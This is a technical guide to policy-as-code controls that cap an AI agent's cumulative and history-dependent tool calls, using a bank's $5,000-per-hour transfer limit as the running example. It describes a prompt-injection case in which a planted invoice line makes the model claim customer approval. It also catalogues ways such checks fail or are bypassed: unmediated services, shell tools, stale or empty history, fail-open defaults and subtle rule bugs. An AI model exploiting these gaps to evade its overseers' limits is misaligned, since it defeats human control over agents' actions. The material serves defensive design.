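# Policy-as-code for cumulative and history-dependent limits on AI agent tool calls

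## Agent tool calls, policy engines and limits that span many calls

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Each action is a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with named arguments, for instance to send an email or move money. A policy engine is software that checks a proposed action and some data against written rules and returns allow or deny. Some organisations now use a policy engine to check their agents' tool calls before they run. They keep the rules as policy-as-code, meaning machine-readable files that a team versions, reviews and tests like any other software.

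The simplest rules apply to a single tool call, such as a rule that an agent may issue refunds of up to $500. Many of the limits that a bank or retailer cares about depend on more than one call, such as a cap on the money that leaves an account in an hour, or a ban on emailing outsiders after the agent has opened a confidential file. A policy engine can apply these limits only if it has a record of what the agent has already done, and most of the difficulty in this subject comes from that record.

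### From proposed call to decision

A language model cannot move money. It produces text, and the program around it (the orchestrator) recognises some of that text as a tool call. Take a bank's service agent with a tool named `transfer_funds`. By the time a call is ready for checking, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "tool": "transfer_funds",
  "customer": "C-1042",
  "args": { "to_account": "A-77", "amount": 2000 }
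}
```

The enforcement point holds each call before the tool runs, until the policy engine has answered. It can be a gateway, a server through which all tool traffic passes, or a hook, a function that the agent's own program runs before each call. Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses a gateway in AgentCore, its platform for running agents. The gateway blocks every call by default and allows only the calls that policies permit. Microsoft uses hooks in its Agent Control Specification, an open format that defines where in an agent's run the checks happen. One of its eight checkpoints, `pre_tool_call`, comes after the model has chosen a tool and its arguments and before the tool runs.

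The enforcement point sends the call to the engine, waits for a decision, and then either forwards the call to the tool or returns a refusal to the agent. Before sending the call, it should add facts from sources the model doesn't control. In the JSON above, the model wrote the tool name and everything under `args`, while `customer` comes from the login. If the model could fill in `customer` itself, it could evade any per-customer limit by changing one string. AWS makes the same distinction in a discount example, where the customer's tier comes from a login token and the order quantity comes from the model.

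AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model can't be responsible for enforcing its own constraints, because its plan can't be trusted. A prompt injection (text planted in a document or a tool result that the model then follows as an instruction) can override a limit stated in the system prompt, because both reach the model as one stream of text. A policy engine outside the model doesn't read the conversation. It receives a tool name, a customer number and an amount, so the wording of an injection can't affect its decision. An exception is Microsoft's format, which also lets classifiers and language-model judges supply evidence to a rule. A rule that relies on such evidence is subject to their errors.

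Some experimental evidence supports this placement. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) reports 3,621 trials of four models against mock versions of two business systems, Jira and ServiceNow. A run failed if protected data reached the agent, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden action went through. With data-handling rules in the prompt alone, 57.6% of runs failed. Adding an external boundary cut that to 0.2%, but lowered the share of runs that fulfilled the task from 79.1% to 60.9%. The boundary also filtered the data that tools returned, so allow-or-deny decisions can't be credited with all of the improvement. The trials are decent evidence for checking calls outside the model, but they included no rules about totals or past events, so they don't show how well history-dependent rules work.

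### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a general-purpose policy engine that engineers also use for servers, networks and deployment pipelines. Its rules are in a declarative language called Rego. The calling software sends a JSON document, which a rule reads under the name `input`; other facts that someone has loaded into the engine are available under `data`. A rule that caps each transfer at $5,000 is short:

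```rego
package bank.transfers

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer_funds"
    input.args.amount <= 5000
}
```

Every line inside the braces must hold for the rule to make `allow` true. If there were a second `allow` rule, either one could let a call through. When no rule succeeds, the result would be undefined, which Rego treats differently from false, but the `default` line makes it false. A call with no amount therefore also gets false. OPA only returns the decision, and the software that queried it has to block the transfer.

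Cedar, which AWS developed, is a narrower language, built for authorization alone. A Cedar policy names a principal (the user, agent or service in whose name the call runs), an action and a resource, and may add conditions:

```cedar
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"transfer_funds",
    resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 5000 };
```

Cedar denies any request that no `permit` policy matches. A matching `forbid` policy overrides every `permit`. If the bank adds a `forbid` policy for frozen accounts, a $2,000 transfer out of one fails even though it satisfies the policy above. The order of the policies makes no difference. According to AWS's *How we designed Cedar to be intuitive to use, fast, and safe*, the language also has no loops and cannot change stored data. Evaluation time is therefore bounded (it grows linearly in the common case and quadratically at worst), and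 a reader can work out what the policies permit by reading them in any order.

OPA and Cedar now both belong to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), which hosts open-source infrastructure software. OPA's technical lead worked at Styra when the foundation took on the project (CNCF, 2018), and OPA later graduated to the foundation's highest level (CNCF, 2021). Its creators have since moved to Apple, but its governance and licence have not changed, according to a community note from Open Policy Agent. AWS released Cedar as open source in May 2023, and the foundation accepted it at the entry level, called sandbox, on 8 October 2025 (CNCF, *Cedar*).

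### Why a rule about one call misses the total

The two rules above are stateless, meaning their result depends only on the current request. Suppose the bank's real limit is $5,000 in agent transfers per customer in any 60 minutes. Customer C-1042's agent transferred $2,000 at 10:00 and $2,000 at 10:20, and at 10:40 it proposes to transfer another $2,000.

| Time | Proposed transfer | Answer of the stateless rule | Total over the last 60 minutes, this call included |
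|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | $2,000 | allow | $2,000 |
| 10:20 | $2,000 | allow | $4,000 |
| 10:40 | $2,000 | allow | $6,000 |

This case serves as the running example from here on. Each transfer is harmless alone, and the third breaks the limit by $1,000.

A lower cap per call doesn't fix this. With a cap of $1,000, six calls still reach $6,000, and an agent calling in a loop can make six in seconds. No stateless rule can implement the limit, because it must give identical requests the same decision. The requests at 10:00 and 10:40 may be identical, including the recipient, yet the limit requires allowing the first and denying the second. Checking the time as well doesn't help, because the same request at 10:40 should be allowed on a day with no earlier transfers.

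The limit therefore needs a stateful rule, one whose decision also depends on recorded earlier actions. In the running example, the rule would add the proposed $2,000 to the customer's transfers since 9:40 and deny the request because the $6,000 total exceeds $5,000. The same request at 11:05 would pass because the 10:00 transfer would have dropped out of the window (the period the limit covers), making the total $4,000.

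AWS's *Temporal policies* states that standard Cedar policies evaluate only the current request. Dogwood, a newer AWS language that extends Cedar, adds conditions on earlier events. Microsoft's format requires the program that runs the agent to pass history, such as earlier tool calls and approvals, into each check. An engine that stores no history can therefore still enforce a history-dependent rule, as long as the record is kept elsewhere.

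### Families of history-dependent rule

The rules that organisations want to apply to an agent's history fall into a few types. The limits in the table are illustrative, except for the total, which is the running example.

| Family | What the rule does | Example for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Rate | Caps how many calls the agent makes within a window. | At most three transfers in five minutes. |
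| Total | Caps the sum of some argument over the calls in a window. | At most $5,000 per customer in any 60 minutes. |
| Distinct targets | Caps how many different values an argument takes within a window. | Transfers to at most four different accounts in a day. |
| Cool-down | Blocks an action for a fixed time after it last completed. | No new transfer within one minute of the last completed one. |
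| Required earlier step | Allows an action only if some other action came first. | Transfers only to an account that the agent looked up in the past hour. |
| Restriction after sensitive data | Blocks an action once the agent has read certain data. | No email to outside addresses after the agent opens a credit file. |

AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* gives working code for limits on rates and totals, cool-downs and required steps. The tool in its examples is also named `transfer_funds`. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) adds counts of distinct values and a ban on contacting external parties after the agent has accessed confidential data.

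These families of limits are poor substitutes for one another. The three transfers in the running example are twenty minutes apart, so they satisfy the cool-down and the rate limit in the table. If they all go to one account, they also satisfy the cap on distinct targets, and only the limit on the total catches them. Forty transfers of $10 to forty different accounts add up to $400, far below that limit, though a fraud team would probably want to know about them. A bank that worries about both patterns needs a rule for each.

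Rates, totals and counts of distinct targets require arithmetic over many past events, while a cool-down or a required earlier step requires finding only one. The last family also depends on a single event, but it has no obvious time window, because the contents of the credit file may still be in the model's context hours later. Microsoft gives the example of an access token for the chat service Slack. The token is fine for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a document marked confidential. The token and its permissions have not changed, so a check on whether the credential may call Slack still passes.

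### What a deterministic answer guarantees

People who sell and build these systems stress that the engine is deterministic. For a stateless Cedar policy, that means identical requests always get identical decisions. A stateful rule needs a longer definition, because the history joins the inputs. Write the decision as

$$d = E(R, q, H)$$

where $R$ is the set of rules, $q$ the request, $H$ the recorded history and $E$ the engine. The promise is that the same $R$, $q$ and $H$ always yield the same $d$. Millstone and colleagues define the term in nearly this way, with "trusted state" where the formula has $H$, and they expressly exclude the behaviour of the system behind the tool. From the customer's side a stateful engine can look erratic, since it allows a transfer at 10:00 and refuses an identical one at 10:40. An auditor who holds the rules, the request and the history can rerun the 10:40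 decision and get the same denial, whatever the model had in its prompt that morning.

That property is useful but weaker than it may sound. Suppose the 10:20 transfer went through an older internal service that bypasses the gateway. The history then holds only the 10:00 transfer, so the engine computes $4,000 and allows the third transfer. It would make the same decision every time it was rerun on that record. Security engineers use the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every relevant call pass through the enforcement point. For rules over time or counts, Millstone and colleagues add that the history must also be trustworthy and in order.

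A complete history doesn't correct a mistaken rule either. If the rule's author types 30 minutes where the bank meant 60, the window at 10:40 starts at 10:10, the total again comes to $4,000, and the transfer goes through. If the agent has a second tool that pays bills and the rule adds up only `transfer_funds`, the agent can exceed the limit by paying bills, even if enforcement is deterministic. Cedar's analysis tools can find a stateless policy that can never apply, or two that conflict, but these checks don't catch a cap that is merely too high. Millstone and colleagues leave the choice of the right limit to a human, who has to know what the bank meant.

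## What the engine knows about past actions

To deny the third transfer in the running example, the policy engine needs a record of the first two. Software has to record each transfer as it happens and make that record available to the engine when the next call arrives. AgentCore does both, while OPA and standard Cedar leave them to whoever builds the surrounding system.

### The life of one event

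When the bank's agent proposes a transfer, the AgentCore gateway receives the call with the caller's login and a session identifier. The identifier is a string that groups related calls and limits how much history a rule can read. The engine checks its rules against the session's recorded events and the new request. If the engine allows the call, AgentCore records a request event and the gateway runs the tool. AgentCore then records a response event if the tool succeeds or an error event if it fails. It also records an error event if the engine denies the call.

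In AWS's schema, all three kinds of event include the tool's inputs, the principal (`eventPrincipal`), the resource the call addressed (`eventResource`, here the gateway), a request identifier and the session identifier. A response event also includes the tool's outputs. An error event has no field for the cause, so a rule can't distinguish a transfer that a policy denied from one that failed inside the bank's payment system.

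The running example would produce the log below. The principal in every row is customer C-1042, whose current account is A-12 and whose savings account is A-77. The log starts with a balance lookup shortly before the first transfer.

| Time | Event | Request | Inputs | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:58:10 | `get_account_balance`, request | r1 | customer C-1042 | |
| 09:58:11 | `get_account_balance`, response | r1 | customer C-1042 | account A-77, balance 310 |
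| 10:00:00 | `transfer_funds`, request | r2 | A-12 to A-77, 2000 | |
| 10:00:01 | `transfer_funds`, response | r2 | A-12 to A-77, 2000 | status ok |
| 10:20:00 | `transfer_funds`, request | r3 | A-12 to A-77, 2000 | |
| 10:20:01 | `transfer_funds`, response | r3 | A-12 to A-77, 2000 | status ok |
| 10:40:00 | `transfer_funds`, error | r4 | A-12 to A-77, 2000 | |

At 10:40 the engine adds the current call to the earlier transfer requests and denies the transfer, so the transfer appears only as an error.

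Some rules need one particular earlier event, which the engine finds by comparing its fields with those of the current call. Say the bank allows transfers only to an account that the agent looked up in the past hour. In Dogwood the condition would be:

```
formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Bank___get_account_balance"::response {
    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount,
    eventResource: resource
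}
```

In each line inside the braces, the name on the left is a field of the earlier event and the value on the right comes from the current request. The first line requires the account number that the lookup returned to equal the destination of the proposed transfer. The second limits the search to events on the same gateway, and AWS requires this line in every such condition. At 10:40 the lookup from 9:58 satisfies the rule. By 11:05 the same transfer would be within the $5,000 limit again, but the lookup would be more than an hour old, so the agent would have to repeat it first.

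According to InfoQ (2026), Dogwood's interpreter turns the temporal condition into an extra field in the request's context, fills that field from the event history, and then runs Cedar.

This lookup rule can easily deny transfers that it should allow. The lookup needs its own `permit` policy. Without one, Cedar denies the lookup by default and AgentCore records an error event, which the condition above never matches. The rule can also deny a transfer sent too soon after the lookup, because AgentCore records a response shortly after the call completes. AWS advises waiting for the first action's response before sending a request that depends on it.

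The rule also needs the lookup tool to declare its outputs. Dogwood generates its schema from the agent's tool list in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Most MCP tools declare only their inputs. Millstone and colleagues cite a 2026 count in which 234 of 1,856 tools on 100 popular open-source servers had an output schema. For the others, someone has to add an output schema to the server or run software in front of it that supplies one and keeps it accurate.

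### Who may write to the record

Suppose the bank requires the customer's confirmation for any transfer above $1,000, and the agent opens an invoice containing the sentence "the customer has already approved this payment". The model treats the sentence as true, reports to the orchestrator that it has approval, and proposes a $2,000 transfer to the account on the invoice. If the orchestrator copies the model's report into the event history, the history will contain an approval and the rule will allow the transfer.

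*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a system that turns a written policy into checks on tool calls. Facts can enter its store only from fields of real tool results and from the user's own turns in the conversation. This keeps out the agent's own claims, whether they come from an honest mistake or an injected instruction. In the invoice case, the store contains no confirmation from the customer, so the check blocks the transfer. A confirmation covers only one attempt, so if an approved transfer fails, the agent has to ask again before retrying.

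The effect of a missing fact depends on how the policy phrases the rule. NOMOS has preconditions, which block a call until something is true, and prohibitions, which block a call while something is true. The precondition "Transfer only after the customer confirms" blocks the call when there is no confirmation on record. The prohibition "Do not transfer from a frozen account" lets the call through if nobody has looked up the account's status. The compiler therefore defaults to preconditions for confirmations and authorisations.

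Restricting the sources isn't enough, because the invoice is a tool result too. The bank's confirmation rule has to apply only to the customer's turns, not to the text of documents. In an AWS example, a share sale requires an earlier response from an `ApproveSale` tool with `approved: true` among its outputs. That works if a person or a separate system produces the answer. If the tool just returns a value that the agent passed in, the agent's claim enters the record as a genuine response.

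Recorded inputs need similar care, because the model chooses most of them even though AgentCore writes the events. This is harmless for `amount`, since the tool transfers the amount that is logged. An optional `reason` argument that the tool ignores would be unreliable, because the model could write anything there.

Strict sourcing also blocks some legitimate work. In a banking test, Yu and colleagues enforced a rule that allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who appeared in the account's transaction history. The rule blocked a genuine bill payment because the recipient's account number appeared only in the bill.

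### Getting history to an engine that keeps none

OPA can hold a copy of outside data, but Open Policy Agent's *External Data* warns that it isn't designed to be the source of truth. The bank's event history would therefore live in a database or a similar store. The simplest way to use it is to put the relevant part into the request. Before asking for a decision, the enforcement point reads the customer's recent transfers and adds them to the input:

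```json
{
  "tool": "transfer_funds",
  "customer": "C-1042",
  "args": { "to_account": "A-77", "amount": 2000 },
  "now": "2026-10-07T10:40:00Z",
  "history": [
    { "time": "2026-10-07T10:00:00Z", "tool": "transfer_funds", "amount": 2000 },
    { "time": "2026-10-07T10:20:00Z", "tool": "transfer_funds", "amount": 2000 }
  ]
}
```

OPA then needs no connection to the store, but the enforcement point has to supply whatever history the rules use. If the bank adds a cap on distinct recipients, a programmer has to change the enforcement point to include account numbers in the history. OPA's documentation recommends this approach for data that changes fairly often or where stale data would cause serious problems, and the data behind a spending limit meets both conditions.

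Alternatively, the bank can load the history into OPA's memory as `data`. OPA can download it periodically as part of a bundle (a package of rules and data), or a separate program can push changes into it. In Open Policy Agent's own example, if the bundle server refreshes its data every five minutes and OPA downloads the bundle every two, the delays add up and the data can be seven minutes old. That wouldn't matter for transfers twenty minutes apart, but an agent in a loop could make hundreds of transfers before OPA received the record of the first. Pushing changes can shorten the delay but not eliminate it.

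A rule can also query the store during evaluation, using Rego's `http.send` function. The rule then fetches only the current data it needs, but each decision has to wait for the network, and the function doesn't retry after a failure. It also works only over HTTP, so a store with no HTTP interface needs a custom API, as AWS's *Retrieving external data for a PDP in OPA* points out.

Open Policy Agent's *HTTP* adds that OPA may reuse an earlier response when a rule repeats an identical query. Suppose the check at 10:40 reused the store's response from the 10:20 check. That response predates the 10:20 transfer, so the engine would compute $4,000 and allow the third transfer. The same page forbids using `http.send` to change outside systems, so other software has to record each transfer that a rule allows.

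| Route | Freshness | Size | Latency | If the store is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the input | As fresh as the enforcement point's own query | One request's history at a time | The enforcement point's query comes first | The enforcement point has to notice and refuse the call |
| Loaded into OPA | Behind by the sum of the copying delays | The whole data set must fit in memory | No network call to the store | OPA keeps answering from its old copy |
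| Lookup during evaluation | Current, unless OPA reuses a response | Only what the rule needs | A network call for each uncached lookup | OPA may return no decision |

An outage is most dangerous when the rule receives what looks like a valid history. If the enforcement point's query fails and it sends an empty `history` list, the total is only the proposed $2,000 and the rule allows the transfer. For the limit to fail closed (deny when the history or the engine is missing or broken), the enforcement point should omit the list after a failed query, and the rule should deny any request without one. Loaded data needs a timestamp so that the rule can reject an old copy. With a lookup, the enforcement point must treat a missing decision as a denial.

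### What two toolkits pass to their rules

The AI SDK, Vercel's library for building agents, has a package that checks tool calls with OPA. By default, its Rego rules receive the tool's name, its arguments, some application context and a `messages` field with the run's full history of model output and tool calls. A rule can therefore add up earlier transfers without an outside store, and the AI SDK's *Policy-Based Tool Approvals* lists running totals among the intended uses.

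That history covers a single run, so a second conversation starts from zero. The documentation's examples also count over a whole conversation, so to enforce a 60-minute limit, the application would have to ensure that each transfer had a timestamp. Developers can replace the default input, but the documentation's sample replacement keeps only the tool's name, the caller's role and the arguments, which leaves rules with no history. Because `messages` mixes tool results with the model's own text, rule authors have to apply NOMOS's distinction themselves and count only the results.

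The package denies a call if OPA returns an error, but it allows any call that no rule matches unless the policy sets a different default. A rule that denies transfers above $5,000 in total would match nothing if the history were missing, so the transfer would go through.

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, a set of packages for checking agents' actions, passes less by default. According to its *Tutorial 08 — OPA/Rego & Cedar Policy Backends*, the toolkit gives Rego whatever context the calling program supplies, and the tutorial's examples contain the current tool's name and facts such as the agent's role and token count. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification for the toolkit, defines the runtime state as an agent identifier, a session identifier, a call count and token usage. To limit the total, a developer would have to add the earlier transfers to the context.

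Even then, the toolkit checks its own YAML rules first and runs the Rego rule only if none of them matches. If a YAML rule allows `transfer_funds`, the toolkit allows the call before OPA can compute a total. If OPA isn't installed, the toolkit can fall back on a built-in evaluator that doesn't support `count` or aggregation.

In a YAML rule, a condition on a missing field counts as false, and the default action is to allow. A rule that denies transfers when `transfers_last_hour` exceeds $5,000 would never fire if the program doesn't supply that field. The draft is also inconsistent about failures of OPA or Cedar. One section applies the default action if every such engine returns an error, while another requires a denial. Anyone who relies on the toolkit for a spending limit can switch OPA off in a test to see what the toolkit does.

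### Keeping a log or keeping totals

Microsoft's call count is a running total, a number that software updates after each call without keeping a record of the call itself. Totals take little storage and are quick to read. The bank could keep one amount per customer, so the engine would never have to go through a list of transfers. However, a total can be used only to answer the question it was designed for.

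After the 10:20 transfer, the stored total for customer C-1042 is $4,000. At 11:05 the bank needs to subtract the 10:00 transfer, but the total doesn't record when money moved. Keeping a subtotal for each minute solves most of this problem. It requires about 60 numbers per customer and leaves an error of up to a minute at the edge of the window. Subtotals don't help with a cap on distinct recipients, which requires checking whether account A-77 has appeared before, or with the lookup rule, which depends on a specific account number.

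A stored total is also hard to revise. All the transfers in the example go from the customer's current account to their savings account. If the bank later decides that such transfers shouldn't count, it can apply the new rule to a log and get zero. It can't do that with a stored $4,000, because the total doesn't include which accounts were involved. Likewise, the bank can correct a duplicate entry in a log but not in a total. An auditor who wants to rerun the 10:40 decision needs the value of the total at that moment, so the bank would have to save it with the decision.

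For limits on money, keeping the log and calculating totals from it seems best. The engine can read the totals for speed, and if a bug corrupts them, the bank can rebuild them from the log.

### Requirements on the record

The times in the record have to come from clocks that the agent can't set and that agree with one another. Suppose one of the bank's two gateway servers runs ten minutes slow and records the 10:00 transfer at 9:50. For a new $2,000 transfer at 10:55, the window starts at 9:55, so the engine leaves out the first transfer and lets the real total reach $6,000. AgentCore can report the exact timestamp it used to order each request, which would help in investigating such a case.

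Events also need an authenticated source. If the code that assembles the history runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent can alter the history. Microsoft recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the fields where security matters most. In AgentCore, a signed token carries the session identifier and the original caller's identity between services, and AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* states that intermediaries can't alter the token.

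Authentication also separates one tenant (a customer or organisation sharing the system) from another. If two logged-in callers send AgentCore the same session identifier, it gives them separate histories. On a gateway without authentication, callers who send the same identifier share one history, so one customer's transfers can use up another's limit. AWS calls temporal policies on such gateways advisory only.

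Field names and units must stay the same for as long as a rule reads old events. If the bank renames `amount` to `value` at 10:30, a rule that adds up only one of the two fields misses some transfers. Switching from cents to dollars under the same name is worse, because every event still looks valid but new transfers count for a hundredth of their value. AgentCore prevents some mismatches by ending active sessions when the bank adds or changes a temporal policy. *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (HKU SPACE AI Hub, 2026) says it does this so that recorded events match the schema that the current policies expect. But the new session has an empty history, so a customer whose agent has already transferred $4,000 gets the full $5,000 limit again.

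A restart can have the same effect if the record is only in memory, so the store has to be durable. Millstone and colleagues report that their company's production system applies temporal and aggregate rules to a durable history. Their public prototype can't run either kind of rule, so outsiders can't check how well the rules work.

The bank also needs a rule for deleting events, because even the short log above contains account numbers and a balance. A limit needs each event only until it leaves the window. In AgentCore, the window can be at most 24 hours long, so a weekly limit isn't possible. Auditors may want the events for years, and the bank could keep a second version for them without the balances. The bank should also check for copies of events elsewhere, such as in the audit log. Microsoft's specification requires every decision to produce an audit entry with a snapshot of the context.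 If that context includes all earlier transfers, a run of 100 transfers adds 4,950 copies of earlier events to the audit log.

### Actions that never pass the enforcement point

The engine can't count a transfer that bypasses the gateway, as with the bank's older internal service. A system's layout can also create gaps. AgentCore's temporal policies apply only while the signed token travels with the request. Its own gateways and runtimes pass the token along automatically within one AWS account and region. If the request goes through another vendor's gateway or the company's own Kubernetes cluster, the company must write code to forward the token. AgentCore can't continue a session across accounts or regions at all.

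General-purpose tools create another gap. The AI SDK's check applies when the model calls a tool directly, so a shell tool can perform an action without triggering the separate rule the bank wrote for that action.

The most direct remedy is to keep the backend's credentials at the enforcement point, as Millstone and colleagues do, so that an agent can't reach the payment system any other way. For money, the bank can also take the total from its ledger, which records every completed transfer, whatever its route. The ledger would also include transfers the customer made by phone, so a limit on agent transfers needs each entry to show whether an agent made it.

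The ledger can't reliably enforce rules about what an agent has read if some reads go unrecorded. If the agent opens a credit file through an unmonitored path, the ledger has no entry for it, and a ban on emailing outsiders afterwards never takes effect. Even for payments, a nightly comparison of the ledger with the event history would find transfers that bypassed the gateway, but only after the money had moved.

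## Counts, rates and totals written in Rego

Once OPA has a complete history, Rego can check a cumulative limit in about ten lines. But small mistakes in those lines can produce a policy that still runs and allows the transfer at 10:40.

### Four limits over one history

Suppose an agent proposes at time $t$ to transfer an amount $a$ to account $r$. The history lists the same customer's earlier transfers, each with a time $t_i$, an amount $a_i$ and a recipient $r_i$. For a window of length $w$, let $W$ be the earlier transfers for which $t_i > t - w$. The limits on rates, totals, distinct targets and cool-downs are then:

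$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{rate:} \quad & \lvert W \rvert + 1 \le N \\
\text{total:} \quad & \sum_{i \in W} a_i + a \le C \\
\text{distinct targets:} \quad & \lvert \{ r_i : i \in W \} \cup \{ r \} \rvert \le K \\
\text{cool-down:} \quad & t - \max_i t_i \ge g
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $N$, $C$ and $K$ are the caps, and $g$ is the minimum gap. The formulas for the rate, the total and the distinct targets include the proposed transfer through the terms $1$, $a$ and $\{r\}$, respectively.

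The running example is a limit on the total, with a window of 60 minutes and a cap of $5,000. If the enforcement point puts the earlier transfers into the request under `input.history`, the whole policy looks like this:

```rego
package bank.limits

default allow := false

now := time.parse_rfc3339_ns(input.now)

recent(span) := [e |
    some e in input.history
    e.tool == "transfer_funds"
    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.time) > now - time.parse_duration_ns(span)
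]

spent := sum([e.amount | some e in recent("60m")])

total_ok if spent + input.args.amount <= 5000

allow if {
    input.tool == "transfer_funds"
    total_ok
}
```

The expression in square brackets after `recent(span)` is an array comprehension, which builds a list. It goes through the history and keeps each event `e` that meets all the conditions after the vertical bar. The comprehension inside `sum` then takes the amount from each of those events. At 10:40 the parts of the policy have these values:

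| Expression | Value at 10:40 |
|---|---|
| `now` | 10:40:00, in nanoseconds since the start of 1970 |
| `time.parse_duration_ns("60m")` | 3,600,000,000,000 nanoseconds |
| `now` minus that duration | 9:40:00 |
| `recent("60m")` | The transfers at 10:00 and 10:20 |
| `spent` | 2000 + 2000 = 4000 |
| `spent + input.args.amount` | 6000 |
| `total_ok` | Undefined, because 6000 is more than 5000 |
| `allow` | `false`, from the default |

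At 11:05 the cutoff is 10:05, so `recent("60m")` contains only the 10:20 transfer and the rule allows the new one. Using `>` rather than `>=` in the last condition matters only when a transfer is exactly 60 minutes old. At 11:00:00 the 10:00:00 transfer no longer counts, but with `>=` it still would.

The other three limits can use the same `recent` function. The numbers here are the ones from the bank's illustrative limits:

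```rego
# At most three transfers in five minutes
rate_ok if count(recent("5m")) + 1 <= 3

# At most four different accounts in a day
targets_ok if {
    earlier := {e.to_account | some e in recent("24h")}
    count(earlier | {input.args.to_account}) <= 4
}

# No new transfer within one minute of the last one
cooldown_ok if count(recent("1m")) == 0
```

To enforce all of them, the bank adds `rate_ok`, `targets_ok` and `cooldown_ok` as further lines in the `allow` rule. The enforcement point also has to include `to_account` in each event.

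The rule for distinct accounts collects them in a set, written with curly braces, because a set keeps only one copy of each value. If the agent has already paid four accounts today and proposes another transfer to one of them, the union of past and proposed accounts still has four members and the transfer passes. A transfer to a new account would raise the count to five.

The cool-down rule checks that no transfer happened in the last minute. This is equivalent to the formula, which calculates the time of the latest transfer. In Rego, `max` of an empty list is undefined, so a literal translation of the formula would deny every customer's first transfer.

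All this code is in Rego v1, which requires `if` before a rule's conditions. Some examples in the documentation for the AI SDK and Microsoft's toolkit still omit it, and current versions of OPA reject that older form by default.

### Clock hours, sliding windows and token buckets

The policy above uses a sliding window, which always covers the 60 minutes before the current call. Many rate limiters use fixed windows, which start at set times such as the top of each hour. For example, the web gateway described in OpenResty's *Limit Request Count* counts requests in a fixed window and resets the count to zero when the next window begins. This takes little memory, because the gateway stores only one number per customer.

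In Rego, a fixed window needs a different cutoff:

```rego
hour_start := now - (now % time.parse_duration_ns("1h"))

this_hour := [e |
    some e in input.history
    e.tool == "transfer_funds"
    time.parse_rfc3339_ns(e.time) >= hour_start
]
```

Suppose the cap is $5,000 per clock hour and the agent proposes transfers of $2,000 at 10:50, 10:55, 11:01 and 11:05. The first two fall in the hour starting at 10:00 and the last two in the hour starting at 11:00, so each hour's total is $4,000. All four pass, and $8,000 leaves the account in 15 minutes. A sliding window denies the transfers at 11:01 and 11:05, because the 60 minutes before each already contain $4,000. The agent can't transfer another $2,000 until 11:50.

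If a cap resets at the start of each clock hour, an agent can transfer up to twice the cap within minutes. Under a $5,000 cap, it could transfer $5,000 at 10:59 and another $5,000 at 11:00.

Daily caps have the same problem at midnight, and the rule's author also has to choose a time zone. If the cap followed Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), a customer in New York would get a new allowance at 8 p.m. in October. Open Policy Agent's *Time Built-ins* describes a `time.date` function that accepts a time zone. A rule can use it to compare the local date of each event with the local date of the current call.

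Kong, an API gateway, approximates a sliding window without storing individual events. It keeps counts for the current and previous windows, and gives the previous count less weight as the current window goes on. Kong's *Enterprise Rate Limiting Library* defines the weight as the fraction of the current window that remains. If the bank applies this method to dollars, the weight at 11:01 is 59/60, so the $4,000 from the previous hour counts as about $3,933. Adding the proposed $2,000 gives $5,933, so the policy correctly rejects the transfer.

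The method assumes that earlier transfers were spread evenly over the previous hour, which can cause errors in both directions. At 11:15 the weight is 45/60, so the same $4,000 counts as $3,000 and a new $2,000 transfer passes, even though the real total for the last 60 minutes would be $6,000. In the running example, the transfers were at 10:00 and 10:20. At 11:05 the weighted total would be $5,667, so the method would refuse a transfer that the bank's limit permits.

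A token bucket limits spending in a different way. The bucket holds at most $B$ tokens and refills at a constant rate $\rho$. If it held $b$ tokens after the last allowed call at time $t_0$, then at time $t$ it holds

$$b' = \min\bigl(B,\; b + \rho\,(t - t_0)\bigr)$$

A call of size $a$ passes if $a \le b'$, and the system then stores $b' - a$ as the new level, along with the time. At most $B$ can pass at one instant, and at most $B + \rho d$ over a period of length $d$.

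The obvious settings for the bank are a bucket of $5,000 that refills at $5,000 an hour. These allow up to $10,000 in an hour, because the agent can empty a full bucket and then spend the refill as it arrives. They also allow the third transfer in the running example. The bucket holds $3,000 after the 10:00 transfer and about $2,667 after the one at 10:20. By 10:40 it has refilled to about $4,333, which covers the third $2,000.

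| Transfer of $2,000 | Clock hour | Sliding window | Weighted approximation | Token bucket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:50 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 10:55 | allow | allow | allow | allow |
| 11:01 | allow | deny | deny | deny |
| 11:05 | allow | deny | deny | allow |
| Total allowed | $8,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |

The bank could choose smaller settings so that the bucket never allows more than the limit, such as a capacity of $2,500 and a refill of $2,500 an hour. But the bucket would hold only about $1,333 at 10:20, so the policy would deny the second transfer even though the hour's total would be $4,000. A limit worded as "at most $5,000 in any 60 minutes" needs a sliding window over individual transfers. For a limit that only protects a server from too many requests, the simpler methods are usually good enough.

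### Valid rules with wrong answers

OPA reports an error when a policy contains invalid syntax, but it can't detect when a valid expression calculates the wrong total. Three small mistakes in the sum rule each let the third transfer through.

| Version of the rule | What it compares with 5,000 at 10:40 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4,000 + 2,000 = 6,000 | deny |
| Amounts collected in a set | 2,000 + 2,000 = 4,000 | allow |
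| History missing from the request | 0 + 2,000 = 2,000 | allow |
| Only past transfers added up | 4,000 | allow |

The mistake with the set is a matter of one pair of brackets:

```rego
# Wrong: curly braces build a set
spent := sum({e.amount | some e in recent("60m")})

# Right: square brackets build an array
spent := sum([e.amount | some e in recent("60m")])
```

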